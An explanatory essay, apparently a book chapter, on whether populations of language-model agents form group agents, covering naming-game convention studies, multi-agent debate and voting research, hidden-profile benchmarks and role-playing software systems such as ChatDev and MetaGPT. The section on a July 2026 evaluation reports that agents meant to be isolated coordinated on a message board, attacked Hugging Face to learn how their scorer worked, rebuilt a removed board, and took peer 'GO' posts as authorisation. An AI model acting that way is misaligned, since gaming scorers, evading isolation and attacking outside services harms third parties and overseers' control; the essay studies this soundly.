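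The researchers ran this game with four language models (Phi-4, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1) and eleven pairs of words, picked because models often favor one word in the pair. With two words and five remembered encounters, an agent's memory has only 1,365 possible states. So the researchers could record how likely each model was to choose each word in each state, then use those probabilities to simulate huge populations without calling the model again. Running the game directly with the models gave very similar results.

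Interaction changed the outcome in three ways. Sometimes it amplified a preference that the agents already had. Sometimes it produced one where they had none. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", single agents were neutral, but populations leaned towards "African", and the lean grew with size:

| Number of agents | Share of runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.599 |
| 10 | 0.720 |
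| 100 | 0.981 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 |

Interaction sometimes reversed an individual agent's preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

A group can reverse its members' initial preference because each agent's preference depends on its history. In an invented example, an agent with an empty memory chooses A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. If two agents agree, each repeats its choice. If they differ, the one that chose A switches to B 90% of the time, while the one that chose B sticks with it 80% of the time. After the first encounters, 16% of agents have agreed on B and 48% have disagreed with their partner, and most of those that disagreed now choose B. About 57% of all agents therefore choose B on their second choice, although each initially favoured A.

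For very large populations, Flint and colleagues describe the process with an equation. Let xₖ be the fraction of agents whose memory is in state k, and let Pₖ(i, j) be the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after it meets an agent in state j. Then

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j).

The first term removes agents from state k as they have new encounters, and the double sum adds agents whose encounters bring them into it. The population stops changing when the two balance, as they always do under complete agreement on either word. For most models and word pairs, either only one of these two agreements is stable, or both are and the population's starting point determines which one it reaches. Chance in early encounters can lead a small population to agree on either word, but it averages out in a large one. The population size at which the result becomes certain ranged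 from 2 agents (Llama, "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (QwQ, "Black" and "White").

The favoured word can depend on the model even when single agents behave almost identically. When the choice was between "her" and "his", populations of QwQ and Phi-4 settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". Each population consisted of copies of a single model, and any agent could meet any other, so the thresholds may not carry over to mixed or structured groups. None of the four models is recent, either. But the experiments show that testing one agent doesn't reveal what a population of its copies will settle on.

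### Why a settled pattern is not yet a goal or a judgment

One might read these results as evidence that the population has a preference of its own. Its choice can differ from what the members favour alone, and a large population may reach the same word from many starting points, which is the sort of evidence one would look for of a goal that nobody wrote down.

But a marble dropped anywhere in a bowl also ends up at the bottom. The marble lacks purposive flexibility, which we can look for in the naming game. Large Llama populations never settled on either "less" or "more", because agreement on either word was unstable. A group that aimed at a common word would have treated this as a failure and tried something else, such as appointing one agent to choose, but these populations went on as before. Each agent aimed to score points with its next partner, and the scoring rule rewarded agreement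 only within pairs, not across the population. When a common word does emerge, it is a by-product of many encounters, as a price is in a market.

A convention also differs from a judgment, which can be wrong and which a group has to make consistent with its other judgments. The words in the naming game are equally good names, so neither choice could be wrong. Suppose instead that the two words were "passes" and "fails", and pairs of agents earned points for giving the same verdict on a software update. Since only agreement earns points, the population might well settle on "passes" for an update that crashes on launch. If it played two further games about whether the update was secure and whether it should be released, nothing would stop the three results from contradicting one another. A statistical measure of synergy might detect that the agents influence each other, but that would not make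 their convention a claim about the update.

### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, a much larger collection of agents went beyond shared conventions. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and intended to keep them apart. Many of the tasks could not be solved in the required way. Some of the agents stuck on these tasks found a place to leave messages for one another, which became a shared store that no developer had planned.

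Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give the fullest account of what the agents did there. They work for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, and spent six days at OpenAI. They count roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked.

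The board let all the agents use what any one of them discovered. They asked and answered questions, shared files and posted results. The agent that had started the main board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Recipients often passed on parts of their work. Investigators sampled 30 agents and found that 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. It never directed all the work, though, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the same division of labour. Some agents searched for openings, some concentrated on communication, and some offered their expertise in exchange for help elsewhere.

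Agents also developed conventions, much as in the naming game. Two of them independently thought of a personal mailbox. Nobody wrote to the first mailbox, but others copied the second, and the practice spread. Unlike the words in the naming game, the conventions on the board had a use. Markers such as HOLD, VETO and "owner" regulated who could do what.

No human could read all the records, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. They warn that the agents may have exaggerated how well coordinated the activity was.

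Andrea Baronchelli, who co-wrote the group-size study, describes the episode as collective cognition in *AI: the swarm is here*, a blog post from before the two August reports. He means what a system can know and do together, which he says requires neither a central mind nor consciousness. An ant colony solves problems that no ant understands, and a bureaucracy remembers through its documents. Grinbaum (2026) goes further in *The Hermon Moment*. He distinguishes the message board from the Board, a social entity that the agents created by using it. The Board outlasted particular agents, had differentiated roles, and could give its members reasons to act, as when one agent reasoned, "We should obey collective." Grinbaum calls this self-transcendence, meaning that individuals produce an order that comes to constrain them as if from outside. He places the Board at "less than corporate agency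 and more than statistical aggregation".

The two accounts are compatible, and neither settles whether the Board was a group agent. Baronchelli's examples of collective cognition include markets, and Grinbaum compares the Board's autonomy to that of queues and markets, which also constrain the people who create them. A collection can therefore fit either description and still be an aggregate rather than a group agent.

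### The three questions put to the board

Hundreds of agents on the board wanted a general way to get a passing score on tasks they could not solve, but a goal shared by many individuals is not by itself a group goal. The sacrifices agents made are better evidence of one. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that ran experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, to obtain information that only others could use. OpenAI likewise observed agents that no longer reasoned about their own tasks and pursued whatever might help the collective. Baronchelli could not have known this when he wrote that the agents were pursuing the objective humans had given them. The group was also flexible, trying several approaches at once, and hundreds of agents changed course when a more promising one appeared.

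But the sacrifices were smaller than they sound. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and several volunteers already believed they had no chance left themselves. Another agent proposed one kind of experiment, then called off its own attempt because the risk to its task seemed too high. Some agents on the board kept to their own tasks, and others read the messages, judged the activity unethical and left. The agents also had no single record of the aim that somebody could have changed to redirect them all. The system partly meets the goal condition, and comes closer to meeting it than any fixed pipeline does.

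Baronchelli takes it as a further sign of organisation that the agents built a new message board after OpenAI removed an earlier one. But the removal erased the old messages, and the agents that built the new board came from evaluation runs that OpenAI started afterwards. OpenAI believes that the agents' habit of seeking each other out grew from training in which models learned to work together. If so, a disposition shared by every new copy can explain the second board, without a group that survived the loss of the first. The events of 12 July also count against a lasting group, because activity dropped sharply when a large fraction of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at once. However, a later wave of agents rediscovered the board and took up at least one of its practices, so some practices did pass from one set of members to the next through the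 record.

The board did much better than Smallville on beliefs. Agents noticed that their working environments sometimes restarted without explanation, and one proposed that a shortage of memory caused the restarts. As more restarts occurred, others posted cases that didn't fit, and the hypothesis lost support. Another agent predicted when the next wave of restarts would come, and its peers soon refuted the prediction. The agents pooled their separate observations, found a conflict, and revised a claim.

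But this worked only when an agent happened to read both messages and chose to reply. The board had no mechanism for comparing new entries with old ones, so conflicts could easily go unnoticed among some 63,000 messages. The agents' most consequential belief was also false. They thought that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they organised days of work around defeating this check, but according to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's scorer made no such check. This doesn't count against group agency, since companies often act on false beliefs. If anything, it shows how far a claim on the board could determine what hundreds of agents did. The requirement of belief integration is partly met, because agents did correct errors on the board, but only haphazardly.

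Decisions varied most. In one case, a small team had agreed that only one member, the owner, could replace a certain file. The file vanished and the owner did not respond. A teammate that had a copy looked up how the team had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown for objections, received none, and restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked it. The team had a rule, a precedent and a binding result, as a well-run office might have. OpenAI reports another exchange in which an agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset, asked its peers to consent or veto, and got a firm refusal.

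Elsewhere, agents followed the same procedures in name only. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about forty seconds to veto it. Another hesitated to act against an outside company until a peer posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and it took this for authorisation. Agents ignored requests to pause and overwrote each other's work. Because anyone could post under any name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one accepted a signature without checking it. No rule for the whole board determined whose GO counted or how many objections were enough to stop an action. Grinbaum also writes that the board had no unified procedure for forming decisions. Small teams sometimes decided as teams, but any agent outside them could disregard the result, so the board meets the third condition only in part.

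## Multi-agent debate

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question separately, read one another's answers, revise their own, and then vote or agree on a single answer. The developer decides from the start how the agents' views will be combined into one decision, whereas the message board of July 2026 had no common rule for doing this. Debate looks more like a committee meeting than any other design does, so it is where we would most expect a group of language-model agents to form judgments of its own.

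### How a debate runs

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set out what became the standard procedure. The program sends a question to several copies of one model, each in its own context, and each copy writes an answer with its reasoning. The program then pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's context and asks for an updated answer. It repeats this step for a fixed number of rounds. By then the agents have usually converged, and if they haven't, the program can take the majority's answer. (An older proposal in AI safety that goes by the same name has agents argue before a human judge. Here the agents settle the question themselves.)

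In one example, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent correctly answered that there were 595 gems. The other muddled the algebra and guessed 225. After reading the correct solution, it adopted the correct number of rubies but subtracted 35 from the number of emeralds, which gave 560. It accepted 595 only in its third answer.

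Du and colleagues tested the procedure with three agents and two rounds on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model that is now several generations old. These are the percentages of correct answers on a hundred arithmetic problems and a hundred school maths problems:

| | Arithmetic | School maths |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67.0 | 77.0 |
| One agent that criticises its own answer | 72.1 | 75.0 |
| Three agents, majority vote | 69.0 | 81.0 |
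| Three agents, debate | 81.8 | 85.0 |

Debate did much better than voting in arithmetic, but its four-point lead in school maths was about the size of the error margins. Some debates reached the right answer even though every agent had started with a wrong one, which a vote on the first answers could never do. But Du and colleagues also saw agents converge on wrong answers and confidently affirm them. They found the agents rather agreeable, perhaps because of how developers train chatbots, and got better results from prompts that made them more stubborn.

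### How much of the gain comes from voting

A debate that ends in a vote combines several independent attempts at the question with a discussion of them. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the two by comparing debate with a simple vote on the agents' first answers. They ran five agents on seven benchmarks, with two, three or five rounds of debate. In one setup, each agent read all the others' answers; in another, it read only some of them; in the third, a central agent combined the answers in every round.

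| Average accuracy (%) | One agent | Best of the nine debate set-ups | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0 | 69.9 | 72.4 |

With Llama, the best debate gained 7.9 points over a single agent, while voting alone gained 10.4. With Qwen, the gains were 1.7 and 4.9 points. On these averages, voting explains the whole benefit of debate, and the discussion reduced that benefit. Longer debates generally did worse than short ones.

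Results varied around the averages. When Qwen agents did arithmetic, a vote on their first answers was right 99% of the time, but after two rounds in which every agent read all the others' answers, accuracy fell to 76%, below that of a single agent. Du and colleagues found the opposite in arithmetic with their older model. On medical questions, debate beat voting by about two points, and the gap stayed about as large when Choi and colleagues gave the agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist. On the two benchmarks they tried with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, voting and the best debates did about equally well.

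### A model in which discussion changes nothing on average

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model of debate. Each agent assigns a positive number to every possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's number divided by the sum of all its numbers. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's number for every agent it sees giving that answer, itself included.

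Suppose that an agent's numbers add up to A, that its belief in the correct answer is p, and that it sees the answers of n agents whose average belief in the correct answer is also p. On average, np of them will answer correctly. The agent's expected belief after the round is therefore

(Ap + np) / (A + n) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. During the debate, lucky rounds move an agent's beliefs towards the truth and unlucky rounds move them away, but these effects cancel out on average.

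For example, suppose five agents each start with a weight of 3 on the correct answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of answering correctly. If four answer correctly, every agent's weights become 7 and 3, and its belief in the correct answer rises to 70%. If only two do, that belief falls to 50%. The average belief over all possible outcomes remains 60%.

A vote, by contrast, improves accuracy immediately. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 68% of the time. If they debate for one round before voting, the figure drops to about 67%, because they have all updated on the same five answers and so tend to be right or wrong together.

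The theoretical model's crucial assumption is that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. If the weaker agent had only counted answers in the treasure chest example, the quality of the other agent's algebra would have made no difference. But Choi and colleagues also found that the average accuracy of individual agents stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the theoretical model predicts. The assumption seems to be a fair description of at least the small language models they tested.

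They also tried to push debates towards correct answers. When the program froze any agent that had reached the correct answer, average accuracy rose above 82%, but this is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the answer in advance. Rules that steered agents towards the previous round's majority brought the average to about 76%, roughly the same as voting without any debate.

### When reading the other answers helps

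Researchers who replied in 2026 accept the theorem and look for debates to which it doesn't apply. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with Hu and colleagues' theorem that debate can beat a majority vote. In Hu's model, the expected accuracy of the next round is higher if an agent has given a response that strongly fits the truth than if none has. The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about whether agents can recognise a good answer when they read it.

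Zhu, Zhang and colleagues change two parts of the debate procedure in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026). They sample more first answers than there are agents and start the debate from the most varied selection, which is more likely to include the correct answer. They also have each agent attach a confidence score from 0 to 10 to its answer, and train the model to give accurate scores and use other agents' scores. In their theory, varied first answers improve only the starting point, and the beliefs remain a martingale afterwards. Confidence scores can make beliefs drift towards the truth if correct answers tend to come with higher scores. Zhu and colleagues report better results than ordinary debate and voting on six benchmarks, but the training also rewarded correct answers, which may explain part of the improvement. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) also attributes improvement to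 training. In its theoretical model, training gives each agent a private critique of the debate, and this critique favours the correct answer.

*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general account. It divides questions into three types by the agents' answers before discussion. Either the majority is right, the majority is wrong but at least one agent is right, or no agent is right. Debate can correct a wrong majority, even when no agent started with the right answer, but it can also lead a correct majority to a wrong answer. Its gain over voting is the number of wrong majority answers it corrects minus the number of correct ones it overturns.

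Suppose that before a debate, most agents are right on 70 of 100 questions, only a minority is right on 20, and no agent is right on 10. If the debate moves the majority to the right answer on half of the 20, to the right answer on one of the 10, and to a wrong answer on a tenth of the 70, the group gains 10 + 1 − 7 = 4 correct answers. If it corrects the majority on only a quarter of the 20, the group loses one correct answer overall.

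A correct minority can prevail only if agents check the answers as well as count them. Zhao and colleagues represent this checking as extra support that an agent adds to each answer's number. Belief in the correct answer rises only if its share of this extra support is larger than its current share of belief. In the example with five agents, the correct answer would need more than 60% of the extra support. If an agent checks badly, the debate goes worse than it would with simple counting.

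Their experiments suggest that this depends on the model. Debate didn't help Qwen2.5-3B, but it did help the newer Qwen3-4B. On Qwen3-4B, a standard debate averaged 74.8% accuracy across eight question sets, against 71.6% for a vote among 20 independent answers, with about the same amount of computation. But most of that difference comes from one set of 60 questions on moral topics, where accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. Without that set, the average advantage is less than one percentage point.

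### When the facts are split among the agents

In nearly all of these experiments, every agent sees the same question and the same evidence. The experiments show whether discussion corrects mistakes in reasoning, but belief integration concerns information held by separate parts of a system. To test for it, researchers must split the evidence among the agents, as in the test with the release team's log and scan.

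Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, did this on a large scale with HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 tasks that follow the hidden profile design from social psychology. All agents receive shared facts that favour a wrong option. Each agent also receives facts that no other agent has, and only these private facts taken together reveal the right option. The agents don't know which of their facts the others lack.

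In one task, four agents acting as village leaders must choose where to evacuate. West City is across a bridge, East Town is beyond a tunnel, and North Hill has a driveway and walking trails. All four know that West City has well-stocked hotels, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the trails to North Hill, which makes North Hill look like the worst option. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving North Hill as the only option.

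Li and colleagues wrote three tasks themselves and adapted five from studies of human groups. They also had GPT-4.1 generate 200 more and kept the 57 that GPT-4.1 agents solved at least 80% of the time when given all the facts, and at most 20% of the time when given only the shared facts and their own private information. If a group fails, the difficulty of the reasoning is therefore unlikely to be the cause.

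The researchers tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, with ten sessions per task. They scored each group by the share of its agents that chose correctly after the discussion. On average, groups scored 30.1%, while single agents with all the facts scored 80.7%. The best groups, which ran on Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 67.1%, 31 points below the same model with full information. GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion. Neither a model's size nor its ability to solve the tasks alone reliably predicted how well its groups would do.

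Human groups also find such tasks hard. Li and colleagues gave three of these tasks to 96 people in groups of four, who chatted for 15 minutes and earned money for correct answers.

| Correct choices (%) | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5 | 38.5 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8 | 23.3 | 73.3 |

Discussion closed about 54% of the gap for the people and about 31% for the agents. The comparison covers only three tasks and one model, so it can't show that human groups are better in general. But since the people also left part of the gap open, anyone who denies that a group is an agent solely because it fails to pool information must also deny that many human committees are agents.

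### Why the facts stay hidden

Agents may fail because nobody mentions the decisive facts, or because they can't combine facts that they have read. To find out which, Li and colleagues changed how the discussion ran on 18 of the tasks:

| Correct choices (%) | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Structured protocol | 80.0 | 72.7 |
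| Every agent first discloses all its facts | 92.6 | 98.2 |

Once the agents had disclosed all the facts, they almost always chose correctly, so the main problem was that they often failed to disclose them. Weaker agents agreed early on the option favoured by the facts they all started with. Stronger ones said when a point was new to them and asked what else the others knew. An instruction to share all information raised GPT-4.1's score on three tasks to only 46.7%. But the standard prompt also told agents to keep each message to one or two sentences. An agent that had eight facts and could not tell which one was private had to leave most of them out. This limit may explain part of the failure that Li and colleagues attribute to poor reasoning about what others know.

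The structured protocol begins with two rounds in which each agent shares one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts, and votes. The agents are not told that their information differs.

Longer discussion did not reliably improve results. GPT-4.1's score rose to 23.3% at 15 rounds but fell to 13.3% at 20. Discussion raised accuracy by about 35 points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, although the larger groups worked on only a handful of tasks. Instructing one agent of four to dissent roughly doubled GPT-4.1's score but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

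A later system, *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), replaces the fixed order of speakers with a controller, a program that works somewhat like the chair of a meeting and never itself answers the question. After every message, each agent reports a probability for each option. The controller tracks how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, whether the last message added anything, and whether the group has become confident on little evidence. It then chooses the next move. It can prompt the agent that disagrees most to explain its position or challenge the leading option, or prompt the agent that has spoken least for new evidence.

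Babu and colleagues tested this with 12 models on HiddenBench-style tasks. They report better decisions than with fixed turns, and in some cases better than when every agent saw all the evidence. They also offer a statistical guarantee, but it covers only the quality of the controller's moves under its own scoring formula, not the correctness of the answer. Together with the results from the structured protocol, their findings suggest that the low scores on HiddenBench reflect how developers usually organise discussions more than any fixed limit of the models.

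### Which decision rules developers use

However good the discussion is, something has to turn it into a decision. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, surveyed 52 systems and sorted them by their rule:

- Dictatorial systems were the most common. One agent, often with a title such as judge, leader or critic, has the final say, though others may advise it.
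- Plurality systems adopt the answer with the most votes. The survey includes majority and unanimity rules here, and places the debates of Du and colleagues in this class.
- Only one system was utilitarian, meaning that it picks the option with the highest total payoff on a scale that comes from outside the group.
- The rest had no collective decision or didn't specify one. They include simulated towns and strictly linear pipelines.

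By this count, one member makes the decision in many systems that look like committees. The survey is from 2024, so the proportions may have changed.

Plurality voting has well-known faults of its own. Suppose nine agents rank three possible causes of a server failure:

| Number of agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Network | Disk | Memory |
| 3 | Memory | Disk | Network |
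| 2 | Disk | Memory | Network |

The network wins with four votes. Yet five of the nine agents think the disk is a likelier cause than the network, and six think it is likelier than memory, so the disk would beat either one in a head-to-head vote. Removing memory from the list would therefore change the winner from the network to the disk, even though memory could not win either way. Zhao, Wang and Peng recommend rules that use whole rankings, and found that voting often helped with as few as three agents, though some models hardly benefited. But a ranking rule still handles one question at a time, so it cannot detect when the group's answers to different questions contradict each other, as they do in the discursive dilemma.

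### Moral judgments that shift in groups

Discussion also changes answers that nobody can check. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models moral dilemmas. Each model first rated alone, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good. Then two or three copies of the same model discussed each dilemma for six rounds, worked towards a shared judgment, and afterwards gave new ratings in private.

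The groups were more willing to accept harm. The shift was clearest in personal dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five, where discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. In impersonal dilemmas, which involve flipping a switch instead, ratings did not change significantly. All six models shifted in the same direction, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three.

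Human groups shift in a similar way, apparently because discussion makes people more sensitive to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found that the pattern varied across models, from a general willingness to break rules to a willingness to break them only when the benefit is large. The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself. For instance, the researchers report that, with all the models pooled, groups became more impartial between strangers and friends, but five of the six estimates for individual models have the opposite sign.

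The shift occurred in the agents' own ratings, which remained changed when each agent answered in private. A poll of the agents after the discussion would therefore show the same result as the group's judgment. The group influenced its members, as the populations in the naming game did, without forming an attitude over and above theirs.

### The release team holds a debate

Suppose agents A, B and C have the judgments in the release table but debate only whether the update should go out. B and C outvote A and hold the update, B on the grounds that it is insecure and C on the grounds that it fails its tests. The result looks coherent, because the contradiction would show only if the agents voted separately on all three questions.

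Exposing the contradiction doesn't resolve it. A standard debate has no step that compares the three results, so the program would return all of them. The developer could implement a version of Pettit's straw vote by adding one more round, in which each agent reads the collective verdicts and the policy and has to help remove the conflict.

Discussion can also remove the conflict before the vote. If B persuades C about security and C persuades B about the tests, the majority judgments on all three questions may be consistent. This is a way around List and Pettit's theorem, because a group that discusses first may rarely have the combinations of judgments that produce inconsistent majorities.

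However, agents are usually prompted only for an updated answer to the question under debate. B and C already agree on that answer, so the conflict between their reasons may go unnoticed. The controller in *Consilience* would have the same problem, because it measures disagreement over the available options. If A also comes to favour holding the update, the measured disagreement will fall to zero and the verdict will be unanimous, but the system will have no settled view about what is wrong with the update.

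### Whether an agreed answer is a belief

When a debate ends, the program returns the answer and usually discards everything else. If someone asks an hour later whether the update passes its tests, new copies of the agents start from empty contexts. They may well contradict what the earlier group agreed on, and nothing in the system will detect the conflict.

A belief normally affects more than the answer to one question. Someone who believes that a bridge is about to flood will avoid it, warn others, and be surprised to see traffic on it. An answer that the program deletes after printing it can't have such effects on later behavior. We still say that a jury found the defendant guilty after the jury has disbanded, but the court keeps the verdict, and later proceedings have to respect it or overturn it. A debate can likewise contribute answers to a company that records them, and then the company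 is a better candidate than the debate for holding the belief.

A subtler reply is that if the same agents would reach the same answer every time, the system seems to have a stable disposition, and some beliefs are little more than that. A sleeping person, for example, still knows what seven times eight is. This seems right for questions that the model can answer from its training, but then the stability comes from the model, and a single copy would have it too. When the evidence is split among the agents, as with the state of the dam and the bridge, the answer depends on which agents disclose what, and the next group may settle on a different one. So an agreed answer is the group's judgment at that moment, and it becomes a belief only if it also constrains what the group later says and does.

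### Debate and the deliberating committee

Debate has a better claim to group agency than anything considered so far. The agents form independent views, give reasons, hear objections and change their minds before a rule commits them to one result. No agent has to be in charge. In the treasure-chest example, the agent with the wrong answer examined the other's reasoning, corrected part of its own, and later gave up the rest. If a promotions committee that worked this way would be an agent, it seems unfair to deny that status to software that follows the same steps.

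The finding that voting often does as well as debate is a weak objection to calling debating systems group agents. A committee whose discussions never improved its decisions could still be an agent, because agency depends on how a group forms and uses its judgments, not on how often they are correct. The HiddenBench results are more relevant because they show that ordinary discussion often fails to combine the members' information at all, although changing the protocol largely fixes this.

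A promotions committee is an agent because it has a continuing brief and keeps minutes, so it has to make next year's decision fit with this year's or give a reason for departing from it. Discussion isn't what makes it an agent, since a reading group discusses just as much, and may even vote on which novel was best, without being an agent on that account. The comparison therefore fails, because a standard debate includes discussion but keeps no minutes. Some human groups, such as a panel that meets only once, also keep none, and they are doubtful group agents for the same reason.

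Of the conditions for group agency, debate best satisfies the one requiring a decision procedure. Voting combines the agents' outputs into one answer, and any agent's vote can tip the result, but no agent can settle it alone. The condition is met when a program then acts on the answer, for example by holding the update even though agent A voted to ship it. In a benchmark, a researcher only compares the answer with a key, so the vote is closer to a poll. If a central agent writes the final answer, the debate meets the condition only in part, because that agent can settle the result whatever the others produce.

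Multi-agent debate partly meets the goal condition. The program stores the question once and copies it into every context, so a single edit redirects all the agents. But the debate then follows a fixed procedure. Even if all the agents agree that the test log is missing, the program still runs the remaining rounds and counts the votes. Agents with tools could look for other evidence, but the group would have no way to pause the debate until they found it.

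Multi-agent debate also meets the belief integration condition only in part. Private facts affect the group's answer, and good protocols bring out most of them, but nothing in the system checks the answer against the group's other judgments. To meet the condition fully, the system would need a record of the answers accepted in earlier debates, a rule that every new answer be compared with that record, and the ability to reopen either the new answer or the earlier ones when they conflict.

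## Role-playing software companies

A standard debate keeps only its answer, but in 2023 three research teams built systems whose agents have job titles and pass their work on, so each agent must work with what earlier ones produced. The simplest, CAMEL, pairs two roles. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate a whole software company, with executives, programmers and testers. Companies are the usual example of a group agent, which raises the question of whether a system that copies a company's organisation also acquires its agency.

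### How an agent gets a job

*CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud et al., 2023) starts with a person who has an idea but may not know how to carry it out. In its example, the person wants a stock-trading bot and names two roles, a stock trader and a Python programmer. A separate agent turns the idea into a specific task, which is to build a bot that monitors social media comments about a stock and trades according to whether they are positive or negative. The agent playing the trader then gives instructions one at a time to the agent playing the programmer, which answers each with a solution, until the trader declares the task complete.

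A role in CAMEL is a text that the program places in an agent's context before the conversation starts. The text names both roles, states the task and sets a format for replies. In early trials, agents swapped roles, repeated instructions back to each other or got stuck in endless loops. The programmer agent's text therefore includes the lines "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" Nothing in the software enforces these rules, so the division of labour lasts only as long as the model follows the text. The programmer agent may refuse an instruction that it can't carry out for physical, moral or legal reasons, but it has to explain why. A developer can also add a critic, either an agent or a human, to choose between proposals.

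ChatDev assigns its roles in the same way. *Think-on-Process* (2024) lists seven: chief executive officer, chief product officer, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer, designer and tester. An agent's role may change from one phase to the next. In MetaGPT, roles also differ in their tools. The product manager can search the web, and the engineer can run code.

### A ChatDev project, phase by phase

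One of the tasks in *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is to develop Gomoku, a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row. The program divides the work into design, coding and testing, and gives each step to a pair of agents. One agent instructs and the other responds until they agree or the program stops them, which it does after ten rounds or after two revisions that leave the code unchanged.

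- Design. The chief executive and the chief technology officer discuss matters such as who will use the game and what its interface should look like. When they agree, the responding agent begins its reply with a fixed marker, and the program extracts the solution.
- Coding. The programmer writes a first version. A second step looks for placeholders, which are functions with a name but no content, and fills them in.
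- Code review. A reviewer reads the code without running it and asks for changes. About 35% of these discussions concerned functions that the programmer had not implemented.
- System testing. The program runs the game, and the tester and the programmer work through the error messages. In almost half of the errors, Python could not find a module that the code needed.

*A Data-to-Product Multimodal Conceptual Framework to Achieve Automated Software Evolution* (2024) describes an early version that also had a documentation phase and delivered a user manual with the software.

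From the second coding step on, the responding agent can ask for details, such as the exact name of a missing library, before it changes anything. When Qian and colleagues removed this option, the share of programs without placeholder code fell from 56% to 47%.

Agents see the whole conversation of their own phase but only the solutions from earlier phases. This keeps contexts short but leaves out the reasons for earlier decisions. Suppose the two executives considered letting people play over a network and decided against it because the client's computers are offline. The reviewer might notice that the design lacks network play and ask the programmer to add it, and neither agent would know that the company had already settled the question.

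### A MetaGPT project, document by document

Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, replaced most of the conversation with documents. They worried that information gets distorted as it is passed along in free conversation, as in the telephone game, and that role-playing agents waste time on small talk, such as asking whether a colleague has had lunch. So they borrowed standard operating procedures from human software teams, which specify which role produces each document, what it must contain and which role uses it next.

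One of their sample projects is a small program that displays the colour values of whatever is under the mouse pointer. (The published demonstration mixes this project with a drawing app, so its code can't be checked against its requirements.)

1. The product manager writes a requirements document. It restates the client's request and sets three goals: the program should be easy to use, accurate and updated in real time. It also describes what users will want and compares rival products, one of which has a cluttered interface.
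2. The architect writes the system design, which selects software libraries, lists the files and defines how the parts call one another. The template has a heading for anything unclear. In this project, the architect wrote under it that the requirement was clear.
3. The project manager turns the design into a list of tasks, one for each file.
4. The engineer writes the code, then writes tests and runs them. If a test fails, the engineer compares the code with the requirements and the design and tries again, up to three times.
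5. The quality assurance engineer writes further tests and corrects any bugs it finds.

The agents publish these documents in a shared store, the message pool. To keep contexts short, each role subscribes only to the kinds of message it needs. The architect, for example, subscribes to the requirements document but has little need for test reports. An agent starts work once all the documents it depends on have arrived. The pool distributes documents but does not compare them with one another.

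### What the first results showed

Each team tested its system against the other's and found its own to be better.

| Test | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues: how well the software runs, from 1 to 4 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| Qian and colleagues: programs that compile and run | 88% | 41% |
| Qian and colleagues: programs without placeholders | 56% | 48% |

The first row covers only seven tasks, which human judges scored. Qian and colleagues ran both systems on GPT-3.5, while Hong and colleagues mainly used GPT-4. The results don't settle which company was better, and both models are long out of date.

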